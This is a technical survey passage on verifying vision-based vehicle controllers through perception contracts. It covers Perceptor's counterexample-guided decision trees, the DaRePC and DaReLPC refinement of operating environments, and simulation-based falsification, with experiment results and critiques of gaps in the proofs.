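The contract can easily exclude harmless reports. Suppose a car is parallel to the lane and one metre from its centre, with an unbiased observer. The largest safe heading error is 9 degrees, or 0.16 radians, so the safe ball has a radius of about 0.16. Because the ball treats metres and radians alike, it also excludes every offset error above 16 centimetres, even though an offset error of a full metre towards the centre is safe if the heading is right. Rescaling the axes would help here, and Hsieh and colleagues note that their method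 extends to other norms and linear changes of coordinates. It would not help where safe and unsafe reports interleave, or where the ball's centre is unsafe and the contract is empty although many individual reports are fine. In the worst cell of a later comparison by Astorga and colleagues, the method included none of the safe training reports.

Each time the solver computes a radius, it finds a concrete state and unsafe report, but the algorithm keeps only the distance and discards the pair. The algorithm therefore cannot use the pair to remove the unsafe side of the set and expand the rest towards the data.

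## Tightening a contract with counterexamples from a solver

Astorga and colleagues built Perceptor, a tool that keeps each unsafe pair the solver finds and uses it to reshape the contract. An engineer supplies a model of the vehicle and its controller, an invariant that holds under perfect perception, and a set of images with known true states. Perceptor then looks for a contract that preserves the invariant and includes every safe report in the training data. The one-pass method of Hsieh and colleagues is designed only to preserve the invariant.

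*Mining specifications in a new world* (Astorga, 2024) places this work within specification mining, which infers a specification for software from examples of its behaviour. Most specification-mining tools either handle complex programs well or prove what they infer, but not both. Perceptor tries to prove correctness and relies on testing for conformance.

### How a round works

1. Label. Perceptor pairs the observer's report on each training image with the true state. Gurobi checks whether the controller, acting on that report, preserves the invariant. If it does, the pair is safe, and otherwise unsafe.
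2. Learn. A decision-tree learner builds a tree that permits every safe sample and excludes every unsafe one. This tree is the candidate contract.
3. Check. Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree permits but that breaks the invariant.
4. Return. Any pairs it finds join the unsafe samples, and the learner builds a new tree. If it finds none, Perceptor accepts the contract.

This is CEGIS with one addition: the safe samples come from real runs of the perception software.

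Suppose the one-dimensional car is one metre to the right of centre, where it can tolerate a perception error of at most one metre to the left, and the errors in the training data lie between −0.3 and 0.3 metres. The first tree has no unsafe samples to exclude, so it permits every error, and the solver might return an error of −5. If the learner cuts halfway between that and the nearest safe sample, the second tree permits errors down to −2.65. A counterexample at −2.6 moves the cut to −1.45, and one at −1.4 moves it to −0.85, which passes. (Errors to the right need a separate cut.) The final limit lies between the worst observed error and the worst tolerable one, and its exact position depends on which counterexamples the solver returned.

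Perceptor's learner, a modified version of Quinlan's C5.0 algorithm, keeps splitting the tree until every leaf contains only one kind of sample. Ordinary tree learners stop when a leaf contains mostly one kind, which makes them robust to noise. In Perceptor, stopping early could drop a safe report or readmit a counterexample from an earlier round.

Each question in the tree compares a sum with a constant. In the simpler setting, the sums use the errors in offset and heading. In the richer setting, they use the true offset, the true heading and the estimate of each. Each sum includes one or more of these values, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. The two errors give eight sums. The four values give 80 by the rule in *dtree_learner.py*, a file from the project's development code, and half of these are the negatives of the other half. A contract that uses only the errors has to apply the same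 limits throughout a region, while one that uses all four values can vary the limits with the car's position.

### The formula that the solver checks

Let $x$ be the true offset and heading, $y$ the reported ones, $\ell$ any hidden quantities such as speed, $s$ the controller's memory and $u$ its latest command. Primes mark values after the controller has acted. Gurobi tests whether this holds for all values:

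$$y \in M(x) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Inv}_{\text{sys}}(x, u, \ell, s) \,\wedge\, T(s, y, s', u') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Inv}_{\text{env}}(x, u', \ell, s').$$

The left side describes a state inside the invariant, a report the contract permits there, and a controller step $T$ that responds to it. The right side requires that the invariant still hold with the new command. The subscripts show whether the controller or the vehicle acts next. The true state $x$ is the same on both sides because the vehicle has not moved yet.

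The lane-keeping controller has no memory, and its invariant compares the states before and after the car moves. The formula then reduces to

$$y \in M(x) \;\Rightarrow\; V(f(x, g(y))) \le \max(V(x), \rho),$$

where $V = \sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$ is the combined error in offset and heading, as in the one-pass experiments. With $\rho = 0$, this error must never grow. A larger $\rho$ lets it grow as long as it stays below $\rho$.

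Gurobi searches for values that make the left side true and the right side false. These include values of the hidden quantities, so a report that is safe at 2.5 metres per second but unsafe at 3 fails the test.

### A learned contract in words

Astorga and colleagues print one of the trees. It applies to a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and points 6 to 9 degrees to the right, back towards the line. Let $p$ be the true distance to the left and $\theta$ the true heading, with headings to the right negative. The reports $d$ and $\psi$ use the opposite signs, so a correct report has $d = -p$ and $\psi = -\theta$. The tree is:

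$$\text{if } p+\theta+d+\psi \ge 0.163 \text{ then } (p+\theta-\psi \ge 0.859 \text{ and } p+\theta+d+\psi < 0.415) \text{ else } \theta+\psi < 0.132.$$

The offset error is $p + d$ and the heading error is $\theta + \psi$, so the long sum is the offset error in metres plus the heading error in radians.

- If the errors add up to less than 0.163, the tree permits the report as long as the heading error is below 0.132 radians, or 7.6 degrees.
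- If they add up to at least 0.163 but less than 0.415, the heading error can be at most $p + 2\theta - 0.859$. This limit is 0.13 radians for a car that is 1.2 metres out and points 6 degrees inwards. It is negative for any car less than 1.07 metres out.
- If they add up to 0.415 or more, the tree excludes the report.

A positive error means the observer places the car too far right, or pointing too far right. The controller responds by steering left, which moves this car away from the centre. The tree does not limit negative errors, because even a very large one can move the car only about ten centimetres towards the centre in one step. A ball centred on the correct report would have to limit negative errors as tightly as positive ones.

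The limits are still crude. At 2.8 metres per second, one metre of offset error changes the steering about as much as 0.16 radians of heading error. A tree whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 cannot express that ratio in a single cut, so it has to approximate the sloping boundary with steps. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written such a contract from the images, although one can interpret it afterwards.

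### Lane-tracking and crop-row experiments

The main test used the same simulated car, roads, lighting and range of states as the one-pass experiments. The training data were 24,144 pairs of true and reported values, spread evenly over those states. Astorga and colleagues divided the states into 40 regions, each 0.6 metres wide and covering 3 degrees of heading, and learned a separate contract for each. They call a region safe if every training report in it preserves the invariant. In an unsafe region, the contract has to include only the safe reports.

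The second test used 7,733 pairs from the crop-row robot, and its results cover 25 regions. The safety requirement also limits the robot's heading to 30 degrees, because beyond that the camera faces the crops and the network fails.

| System and invariant | Values in the tree | Safe regions solved | Unsafe regions solved | Average seconds, safe / unsafe | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s, $\rho = 0$ | 2 errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 577 / 378 | 35 |
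| Car at 2.8 m/s, $\rho = 0$ | 4 values | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 1,035 / 962 | 64 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, $\rho = 1$ | 2 errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 72 / 175 | 24 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, $\rho = 1$ | 4 values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 97 / 100 | 79 |
| Car at 2.5–3.0 m/s, $\rho = 1$ | 2 errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 252 / 664 | 92 |
| Car at 2.5–3.0 m/s, $\rho = 1$ | 4 values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 321 / 872 | 141 |
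| Crop-row robot, $\rho = 1$ | 2 errors | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 4.6 / 257 | 79 |
| Crop-row robot, $\rho = 1$ | 4 values | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 | 3.4 / 1,110 | 114 |

Across the six car experiments, Perceptor found a contract in 209 of 240 cases, or 87 per cent. According to the paper's text, Perceptor succeeded in all 30 safe regions for the car at constant speed with four values, but the results table gives 26. A later table's total of 33 regions (26 safe and 7 unsafe) confirms the lower figure.

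The four-value version had four failures there, but the two-error version solved all 30 regions with the same data and the same invariant. An error is the difference between a true and an estimated value, so every two-error contract can also be written as a four-value contract. The four-value version could therefore have expressed a suitable contract for every region, but the learner did not always find one. With ten times as many sums to choose from, it can separate the samples seen so far in many more ways, most of which will fail the next check. Oddly, the four-value version solved all 40 regions in the harder problem, where the speed could vary. Small differences between these rows probably mean little, since success depends in part on which pairs Gurobi happens to return.

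The development code shows some of the ways a run can fail. *dtree_synth.py*, the script that runs the loop, stops work on a region after 500 rounds, or earlier if the solver reaches no verdict. The learner rounds its inputs to the nearest 1/1024 and raises an error if every new counterexample repeats an old one. An engineer should record which of these happened, because only reaching the 500-round limit suggests that more computing time might help.

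The finished trees are small. In the crop-row robot's safe regions, every four-value contract has a single permitting branch and is therefore convex. The advantage of these contracts over a ball comes from their shape and position. Non-convex contracts matter more in the unsafe regions, where one tree needed 14 branches.

### What relaxing the invariant changed

With $\rho = 0$, the combined error must not grow at all, and even a good observer violates this requirement in mid-lane. Setting $\rho = 1$ raised the number of safe regions from 22 to 30 and cut the average time for the two-error contracts in safe regions from 577 to 72 seconds. LaneNet and its training images were the same in both cases.

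The relaxed rule still keeps the car in its lane. The largest combined error at the start is 1.23, for a car 1.2 metres from the centre and at an angle of 15 degrees. If the error never exceeds the larger of its starting value and 1, the car stays within 1.23 metres of the centre, which is inside the lane's limit of 2 metres.

But in mid-lane the relaxed rule permits any report, as the looser one-pass invariant did. In the 20 regions within 0.6 metres of the centre, $V$ is at most 0.65 and one step at full steering lock adds no more than about 0.13, so the first tree, which permits everything, passes immediately. The loop therefore had to refine the tree only in the 20 outer regions, ten of them safe and ten unsafe. At constant speed, it solved 18 of these with two errors and 13 with four values. At variable speed, it solved 16 with two errors and 20 with four values.

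The result "30 of 30 safe regions" therefore reflects the invariant as much as the learner. Someone choosing $\rho$ can do the same arithmetic beforehand, and can expect the contracts in the middle to give no information about the observer when $\rho$ is this large.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) later made the Lyapunov function part of the contract's definition. They describe the invariant-based contracts as a special case of their own.

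### Tests on closed-loop runs

To test whether the contracts hold beyond the training images, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each, with at least 400 pairs per drive, and 400 robot runs of 10 seconds each. The closed loop actually visits these test states, so they are more relevant than evenly spread states would be. However, successive images in a run are nearly identical, so the pairs provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

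Their score, which they call precision, is the share of pairs that the contract classifies correctly, with safe reports inside and unsafe ones outside.

| System and invariant | Values in the tree | Safe regions | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, $\rho = 0$ | 2 errors | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Car, $\rho = 0$ | 4 values | 91.6% | 53.6% |
| Car, $\rho = 1$ | 2 errors | 99.9% | 79.6% |
| Car, $\rho = 1$ | 4 values | 99.9% | 88.6% |
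| Crop-row robot, $\rho = 1$ | 2 errors | 100% | 83.3% |
| Crop-row robot, $\rho = 1$ | 4 values | 100% | 99.5% |

If a contract is correct, no report inside it can break the invariant, so every misclassified pair must be a safe report that the contract wrongly excludes. The 99.9 per cent figure for the car also includes the mid-lane regions, where the contract permits every report and so cannot misclassify any pair.

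The safety argument depends on the share of all reports that lie inside the contract, which can differ widely from the contract's precision in an unsafe region. If half of the observer's reports there are unsafe and the contract excludes exactly those, its precision is 100 per cent, but only half of the reports conform to it.

Astorga and colleagues also propose using the contracts as monitors in instrumented test vehicles. Checking one report takes about 0.003 seconds. Such a monitor can catch errors that happen to cause no harm. In one of their images, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes and points towards the middle lane, but LaneNet detects only two lanes. The controller acts as if the car were in the left-hand one and holds its heading when it should steer right. At low speed this preserves the invariant, so monitoring the car's position would not reveal the error. At higher speed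 the same report leads to a violation of the invariant, and the contract excludes the report at any speed.

### Comparison with the one-pass method

At constant speed with $\rho = 1$, the one-pass method took 5.3 seconds per region and returned a result for all 40. With its extra rounds, Perceptor took about 95 seconds and solved 38 regions with two errors and 33 with four values.

Where Perceptor succeeded, its contracts included almost all of the safe training reports. The one-pass contracts included an average of 95 per cent of these in the safe regions and 51 per cent in the unsafe ones. On new images drawn evenly from the sampled states, both versions of Perceptor averaged over 96 per cent precision in the unsafe regions, compared with 57 per cent for the one-pass method. Precision in Perceptor's worst unsafe region was 72 per cent for the two-error version and 81 per cent for the four-value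 version.

These averages slightly overstate Perceptor's performance because they exclude regions without a contract, which are presumably the hardest. The gap in the unsafe regions is too wide for this bias to explain. For a safe region, though, trying the one-pass method first takes only a few seconds.

### When the solver raises a false alarm

Gurobi sometimes returns a pair that the candidate contract already excludes. Astorga and colleagues call such pairs spurious and attribute them to approximated trigonometric functions and floating-point arithmetic. They differ from the spurious reports in the one-dimensional example, which the contract permits. Perceptor rechecks each pair with Z3, a logic solver, and discards those the contract excludes.

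If Gurobi returns only false alarms, meaning pairs that turn out to be invalid, Perceptor accepts the contract. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proof, because a valid counterexample may exist elsewhere. A proof requires the solver to establish that no counterexample exists. The paper does not report how many contracts were accepted on the basis of false alarms alone, so a reader cannot tell how many of the solved regions have a proof.

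The recheck also doesn't run the vehicle model again. In the development code, *teacher_base.py* only inserts the pair into the contract and evaluates the result. It therefore misses a pair that satisfies the contract but breaks the invariant only because of an approximation. This mistake is fairly harmless because it removes an acceptable report and leaves the contract tighter than necessary.

The opposite mistake, where an approximation makes an unsafe step look safe, matters more because Gurobi then returns no counterexample for Z3 to check. Gurobi replaces the tangent function with a series of straight segments, according to the reference page for *Model.addGenConstrTan()*. It had no built-in support for the arctangent in the Stanley controller, and the reply to Chaymae in the thread *arctan in gUrobi optimization (python)* on Gurobi's support forum recommends a similar approximation.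 Strict inequalities cause a smaller gap. Gurobi cannot express "less than 0.415", so the development code checks "at most 0.414" and leaves a narrow range of permitted reports unexamined.

A final check with a second tool, like the one that Hsieh and colleagues ran, would suit Perceptor, because it would have to run only once per region and the trees are small. The development code contains an unfinished check based on dReal, a solver that handles formulas with trigonometric functions and can prove that no counterexample exists despite rounding, but the step that translates a contract into dReal's format is missing. Gurobi has changed since then, and according to its *genconstrnl (deprecated)*, users of version 14 should replace the old function constraints with nonlinear ones. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to rewrite those constraints and could measure how often false alarms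 still decide the outcome.

### Reports that the contract leaves out

In the ten unsafe regions, LaneNet has already produced reports that violate even the relaxed invariant. The contract for those regions excludes these reports, as in repair (c) of the one-dimensional example. It is therefore a requirement for a better network and proves nothing about the present car.

The development script also leaves out images for which the network returned no usable numbers, counting them as neither safe nor unsafe. On the road, a missing estimate is a perception failure, and the controller still has to do something in that time step. A safety claim should include what the controller does then, or at least how often estimates are missing.

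The claim also cannot exclude the unsafe regions, because they all lie more than 0.6 metres from the centre, within the range of starting positions that Astorga and colleagues specify. A car that starts in mid-lane can also drift into them, since the contracts in the middle permit any report. For the same reason, it can turn past 15 degrees, where both the 40 regions and the one-pass grid end.

Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, accepts an imperfect match between model and component as a compromise and estimates the mismatch by sampling. Miao and colleagues (2026) still validate conformance empirically. A small estimated mismatch is useful in the safe regions. In the unsafe regions, the mismatch consists of the reports that steer the car out of the invariant, so a claim about the present network must exclude some starting positions or some lighting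 and road conditions.

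## Shrinking the environments and splitting the initial states

Perceptor can show that an observer makes unsafe reports in some states, but it does not determine the conditions under which the present vehicle is still safe. In 2023, Li and colleagues automated the search for those conditions with the algorithm DaRePC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts). If the closed-loop check fails, DaRePC drops some environments and refits the contract to the remaining data. It never removes individual unsafe reports from the contract. A successful run returns a contract and the set of environments for which it passed the check. Mitra and colleagues describe this as discovering the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers can expect it to work safely.

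### How the algorithm runs

An engineer supplies the initial states $X_0$, the environments $E_0$, a nominal environment $e_d$ and a requirement $R$ that may change over time. The engineer also chooses a larger set of states to sample from and a target conformance, the share of reports that the contract should cover.

1. Sample. DaRePC draws pairs of states and environments, runs the observer on each pair and records the reports.
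2. Fit the centre. Regression on these data gives a function $M_c(x)$ that predicts the report in each state.
3. Set the radius. DaRePC measures how far each report lies from its predicted centre. Quantile regression then fits a function $M_r(x)$ that is at least as large as this distance for a chosen share of the samples. That share is the target conformance plus a small margin for sampling error.
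4. Compute reachable sets. DaRePC takes a piece of the initial states from a queue, which at first contains only $X_0$ itself. It over-approximates the states that the system can reach from this piece at each time $t$ when the contract replaces the observer.
5. Compare each reachable set with $R$. The result decides whether DaRePC accepts the piece, stops with a counterexample or refines.

Steps 2 and 3 give a ball-shaped contract:

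$$M(x) = \{\, y : \|y - M_c(x)\| \le M_r(x) \,\}.$$

With a target of 90 per cent and a margin of 1, this ball leaves out up to 9 per cent of the sampled reports, those unusually far from the centre for their state. DaRePC excludes these reports because they are rare, whether or not they would do any harm, while Perceptor excludes reports because they are dangerous.

If the reachable set stays inside $R$ at every time, DaRePC accepts the piece and takes the next one from the queue. When the queue is empty, it returns the current contract and environments.

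If the whole reachable set lies outside $R$ at some time, DaRePC stops and returns the piece and the current environments as a counterexample. As long as the observer conforms to the contract, this over-approximated set contains every state the real system can be in at that time, so every real run from that piece has failed. Shrinking never removes the nominal environment, so the system fails from these initial states even in the conditions it was assumed to handle. This makes the counterexample much more informative than a single bad pair from Perceptor.

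In the remaining case, where the reachable set is partly outside $R$ at some time, DaRePC splits the piece in two, puts both halves in the queue, shrinks the set of environments towards $e_d$ and fits a new contract. DaRePC does most of its work in this branch, because a loose contract usually leaves at least part of the reachable set inside $R$. Both the piece and the contract have to be small before the whole set can end up outside. For the one-dimensional car, the contract always permits the correct report, which halves the offset. Some of the reachable set therefore stays in the lane, so DaRePC could never return a counterexample for that car.

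### Which environments go

In theory, any shrinking rule works as long as it converges on the nominal environment. The safety requirement determines when the loop shrinks the set of environments. The rule that Li and colleagues tested then removes environments where the perception error is large, along with all samples from them.

The size of a perception error only roughly indicates how dangerous it is. In lane keeping, errors that make the controller steer towards the centre are usually harmless, but the shrinking rule still counts their full size. It can therefore discard an environment with large harmless errors and keep one with smaller errors that all push the car outwards. If the kept environment causes another failure, later rounds will shrink the set of environments further, but they do not restore the environments that earlier rounds removed.

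Li and colleagues tested how shrinking the set of environments affects the contract, using 80,000 samples from a landing system and a target conformance of 85 per cent. Three rounds of shrinking left 71,215 samples, and six rounds left 62,638. In the states and dimensions they plotted, each contract lay inside the previous one. Although the contract became tighter, the share of remaining samples inside it rose from 85.9 to 87.5 and then to 89.1 per cent, because shrinking had removed the environments with the worst reports.

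### Splitting removes no starting states

DaRePC puts both halves of a split piece back into the queue and returns a contract only after every piece has passed. Splitting therefore removes no initial states, unlike the repair that shrinks the claimed states. It helps because tools usually compute tighter reachable sets from smaller initial sets, and because it can isolate the initial states that fail.

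But DaRePC also shrinks the environments at every split, so the result does not show which change was needed. Suppose it runs on the one-dimensional car, starting with all offsets up to one metre and all levels of glare. The first reachable set extends to 1.2 metres, so DaRePC splits the starting set at the centre line. If the shrinking rule also halves the range of glare, both parts of the starting set now pass, but they would have passed without the split because limiting the glare was enough. Splitting alone would have been enough if the reachable set was too large only because the tool is imprecise on wide starting sets. In that case, DaRePC excludes environments unnecessarily.

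An engineer can separate the two by splitting the initial states first and shrinking the environments only when small pieces still fail. This takes more reachability computations but no new images.

All the pieces also share one set of environments, so if the starts in one corner cause trouble in fog, DaRePC removes the fog for every start. A run's log can support a more detailed claim than its output, because a piece that passed in an early round passed for all the environments left at that point, including any removed later.

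DaRePC also does not recheck an accepted piece after later refits, yet Li and colleagues state that the final contract is correct for all of $X_0$. That follows if each new contract permits only reports that the previous one permitted. Their test suggests this is typical, but regression doesn't guarantee it, because the centre can move when samples are removed. Rerunning the reachability check on every piece with the final contract would close this gap in the argument.

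### Two flight systems

Li and colleagues applied DaRePC to a landing aircraft and a racing drone, both in simulation.

The aircraft's state consists of its three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed. The observer estimates everything except speed from a camera image. The reference path begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees, at 10 metres per second. If the aircraft leaves one of the shrinking boxes around this path, it has to break off the approach, which is expensive but is not a crash.

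The environment has two factors: the strength of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the sun's angle relative to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees). A spotlight represents the sun. The nominal environment has an ambient light strength of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0.

The drone has to fly through a series of gates without leaving a pipe-shaped region. Its particle filter estimates position and yaw, and other sensors measure roll and pitch. The images come from a neural radiance field, a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can render it from any viewpoint. Fog ranges from 0 (clear) to 1 (heavy) and light from −1 (dark) to 0 (bright). The nominal environment is clear and bright.

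| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Samples required | about 34,000 (40,000 used) | 5,756 |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled reports inside the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Reports inside the contract on simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the environments kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the environments removed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

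The simulated runs started from random states in $X_0$ and used random environments. For both systems, the contract covered a larger share of the reports on these runs than of the original samples. The aircraft samples spanned a wide set of states, and a controlled approach never visits most of them.

### What the landing runs show

All 30 landing runs in the kept environments stayed inside the boxes, but one left the computed reachable set. The safety argument rules this out only for an observer that always conforms to the contract, and roughly 410 of this observer's about 30,000 reports fell outside it. That is an average of 14 per run, so the observer probably violated the contract in many of the 29 runs that stayed inside the reachable set. The set allows for the worst permitted report at every step, which leaves a lot of room for an occasional report that is even worse. In the run that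 left the set, the aircraft stayed within the requirement only because of the distance between the set and the boxes, and no proof covers that case.

Thirty safe runs are modest evidence on their own. If each run had a 1-in-20 chance of failing, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that all 30 were safe.

Eight of ten runs in the removed environments left the boxes, so the loop had found conditions that violate the requirement rather than discarding environments at random. The other two runs met the requirement, as expected, since DaRePC removes whatever it can't prove safe.

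The kept environments form a non-convex region. DaRePC removed many environments with a light level below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch close to the nominal light level, from 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. Perception is reliable at the same sun angles when the light level is 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun makes up for the weak ambient light.

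An operating rule with one range for light and another for sun angle cannot describe this region. If such a rule allows both the nominal environment and the dim patch with a low sun, it also allows light levels from 0.95 to 1.0 with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, which is part of the glare patch. The operator has to either give up the dim patch or use a rule that combines the two measurements.

### Starts that fail in every light

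The landing system passed for a small set of initial states, with heights between 118 and 122 metres and positions along the approach that varied by 10 metres. Li and colleagues also tried a larger set that contains this one, with heights between 100 and 140 metres and positions that varied by 30 metres. The other ranges were the same, so the larger set is 30 times the size.

This time DaRePC returned a counterexample after splitting the initial states five times and shrinking the environments eight times. The counts can differ because DaRePC also shrinks the environments when it splits another set of initial states in its queue. All 30 simulated runs from the failing initial states in the remaining environments violated the requirement.

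DaRePC stopped at this point and returned no contract for the rest of the larger set, although the small set inside it had already passed. If both results hold, the failing initial states are all outside the small set, because both claims include the nominal environment. After a counterexample like this, an engineer can remove the failing piece and rerun the loop on the rest. Alternatively, the engineer can start from a small set and enlarge it, which produces a usable claim sooner.

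### A lower target for the drone

Li and colleagues lowered the target conformance for the drone to 70 per cent because its perception is highly sensitive. A lower target gives a smaller ball and therefore smaller reachable sets, which makes the proof easier, but the set of kept environments does not show this. The effect is similar to removing offending reports from the contract, except that the lower target removes the reports furthest from the centre.

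The drone's contract covers 72.4 per cent of the samples, and the observer's reports fell outside it on the rest. In the simulated runs, about one report in 16 still fell outside. All 20 runs nevertheless stayed within the computed reachable sets, which is better evidence for the drone's safety than the proof is. The runs all began in a very small region, 0.02 wide in each position coordinate, or 2 centimetres if the coordinates are in metres.

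The environments that DaRePC kept for the drone form a rounded region around the nominal one. That environment has the clearest air and brightest light in the range, so the region can extend only towards more fog and less light. Its simple shape suggests that the effects of fog and low light add together, with nothing like the landing system's glare patch. The boundary separates the runs well, since 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

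Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in January 2024 that Boeing planned to land an experimental plane with these methods later that year, and that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

### From reachable sets to a Lyapunov function

In 2025, Li and colleagues kept the fitting method and replaced the correctness check. Their new algorithm, DaReLPC, has to prove that the system converges to a target set $X^*$ and no longer computes reachable sets. It uses a Lyapunov function $V$, which is at most some constant $c$ inside the target set and larger than $c$ everywhere else. A Lyapunov perception contract is a contract that the observer conforms to and that makes $V$ fall outside the target, whichever permitted report the controller receives:

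$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, y) \le -W(x) \quad \text{for every } y \in M(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $V$ changes over time, since the model is now in continuous time and $f$ gives the velocity of the state. $W$ is positive outside the target set, so $V$ has to fall there. Once the system is in the target set it can't get out again, because $V$ would have to rise above $c$ in a place where it is falling. (The theorem in the paper also requires that $V$ never rise inside the target set. The algorithm does not check this, and the argument does not need it.)

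DaReLPC divides a region of interest into a fine grid. For each cell, the tool CROWN computes an upper bound on the rate of change of $V$ over all states in the cell and all permitted reports. It does this by passing linear bounds through each step of the calculation. The check succeeds if the upper bound is negative for every cell that is at least partly outside the target set. If it fails, DaReLPC shrinks the environments, refits the contract and tries again.

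This loop is simpler than DaRePC's because it has no queue of initial states and never returns a counterexample. If the system is unstable even in the nominal environment, the loop as written keeps shrinking the environments without end. Li and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, but in practice the loop needs a limit on the number of rounds.

### Landing with simulated and satellite images

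The 2025 study uses the same approach path, but a different model of the aircraft. The state consists of position and orientation, both measured relative to a reference point that moves along the path. The observer estimates only the position, because gyroscopes measure the orientation directly. With $p$ for the position error in metres and $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$ for the errors in roll, pitch and yaw, the Lyapunov function is

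$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\|p\|^2 + 5\,(1-\cos\phi) + 5\,(1-\cos\theta) + 5\,(1-\cos\psi).$$

The target set is $V \le 6.48$. Inside it, the position error is at most 3.6 metres, since $3.6^2/2 = 6.48$. Outside this set, $V$ must fall by at least 0.001 per second.

Li and colleagues ran DaReLPC on two sets of images. The first came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as in the 2023 study. The second came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light levels from 0.6 to 1 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. Its nominal environment was the original view, with unchanged lighting and no snow. They report that DaReLPC found a contract and a set of environments with proven stability for each image set, and that the environment sets were again non-convex. The Google Earth images show real airports, which matters because a contract fitted to one artificial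 runway might reflect that runway's textures. But the snow and dimmer light are computer-generated, so the images don't test the observer against real weather.

### A state in which the function cannot fall

The published Lyapunov function has a weakness. If an aircraft is level with its reference point and flying parallel to the path, 4 metres to one side, then $V = 8$. This is outside the target set, so the condition requires $V$ to fall.

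At that moment, the rate of change of $V$ is exactly zero for every report and every command. The aircraft is not getting closer to the path. A turn would eventually bring it closer, but the orientation terms are flat at zero error, so starting to turn does not change $V$. Changing speed does not change $V$ either, because the aircraft is neither ahead of its reference point nor behind it.

The condition fails in this state even with perfect perception, so removing environments cannot help. A run that passes with this function must have used a region of interest that excludes such states. These states are not unusual, since the initial states in the 2023 landing study included aircraft up to 5 metres to the side of the path with a yaw within 0.001 radians of the runway direction.

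The preliminary check with perfect perception, run on the same grid, would reveal this problem. The fix is to use a different function, such as one that also decreases when an aircraft beside the path turns back towards it.

### What changes when stability replaces bounded-time safety

Unlike a reachability check, the Lyapunov check needs no time horizon and accumulates no over-approximation error over a long run. It also covers many more initial states than a box a few metres wide.

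The argument does not necessarily cover every start in the region of interest, because a system can begin there and drift into states outside it, where nobody has checked the condition. It holds for starts with $V \le k$ if all states with $V \le k$ lie inside the region. Since $V$ decreases outside the target set, a run from one of these starts never leaves the set of states with $V \le k$. The safety claim should state the largest such $k$.

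A guarantee of convergence also doesn't ensure that the system arrives soon enough for a landing. The approach covers 2.3 kilometres at 10 metres per second and takes about 230 seconds. At the guaranteed rate of 0.001 per second, $V$ falls by only 0.23 in that time. With no error in orientation, this is enough to bring an aircraft into the target set if it starts within 3.66 metres of its reference point, only 6 centimetres beyond the limit. An aircraft that starts 10 metres away is guaranteed to stay within 10 metres, but it might need 12 hours to reach the target set. The real system is presumably much faster, and CROWN's bounds may already show this. They should be saved for each cell, because the slowest guaranteed rate determines whether the proof covers an approach of normal length.

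The shrinking boxes of the 2023 study directly specify how close the aircraft has to be at each stage, and a reachability check either confirms this or doesn't. To get the same result from a Lyapunov function, one would have to show that $V$ decreases fast enough to keep the aircraft inside the boxes as they shrink.

When a check fails, DaRePC's reachable set shows when the system may violate the requirement, while DaReLPC identifies a grid cell in which $V$ might rise. The cause of a DaReLPC failure may be the observer, a cell too large for a tight bound, or a poor choice of $V$. DaReLPC removes environments in all three cases. Splitting the failing cells first would be safer. Splitting every cell would produce too many, because a grid with 20 divisions in each of six dimensions already has 64 million.

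### Using a vehicle outside the certified environments

Both algorithms leave some conditions in which nothing has been proved, and a vehicle may still meet them. The contract alone doesn't help during operation because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, checking a report against $M(x)$ requires the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know.

Miao and colleagues turn the contract round. The preimage of a report $y$ is the set of true states in which the contract permits that report:

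$$M^{-1}(y) = \{\, x : y \in M(x) \,\}.$$

If the observer conforms, the true state is always in this set. Their cruise-control module acts on the riskiest state in the set, which for a car following another is the one with the shortest gap. The preimage is hard to compute directly, so they train a Bayesian neural network to predict the true state from the report. The network outputs a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate.

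Miao and colleagues attribute the module's failures to preimages that did not fully conform, so the set of plausible states could miss the true one. Running the module in environments that the refinement loop has removed carries the same risk, since the preimage has to be fitted to data from those environments. The module also has no distance to correct if the observer fails to see the car ahead, as theirs did in one bad-weather scene.

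## Counterexamples from simulation and from surrogate perception models

A counterexample can also be a whole run, from the starting position to the moment the car leaves its lane. Engineers call the search for such runs falsification. A falsifier picks starting states and environment conditions, simulates the closed loop with the actual perception software, and uses the results to pick the next conditions. It needs no contract and no equations for the camera.

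### A loop that changes the controller

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) builds a three-step refinement loop around a falsifier. The first contract assumes perfect perception, so it permits only the correct report in each state.

1. Design. A search looks for controller settings that keep the system safe under every report the contract permits.
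2. Falsify. VerifAI, a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, simulates the new controller with the actual perception software and looks for unsafe runs. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which favours conditions that earlier runs suggest are dangerous.
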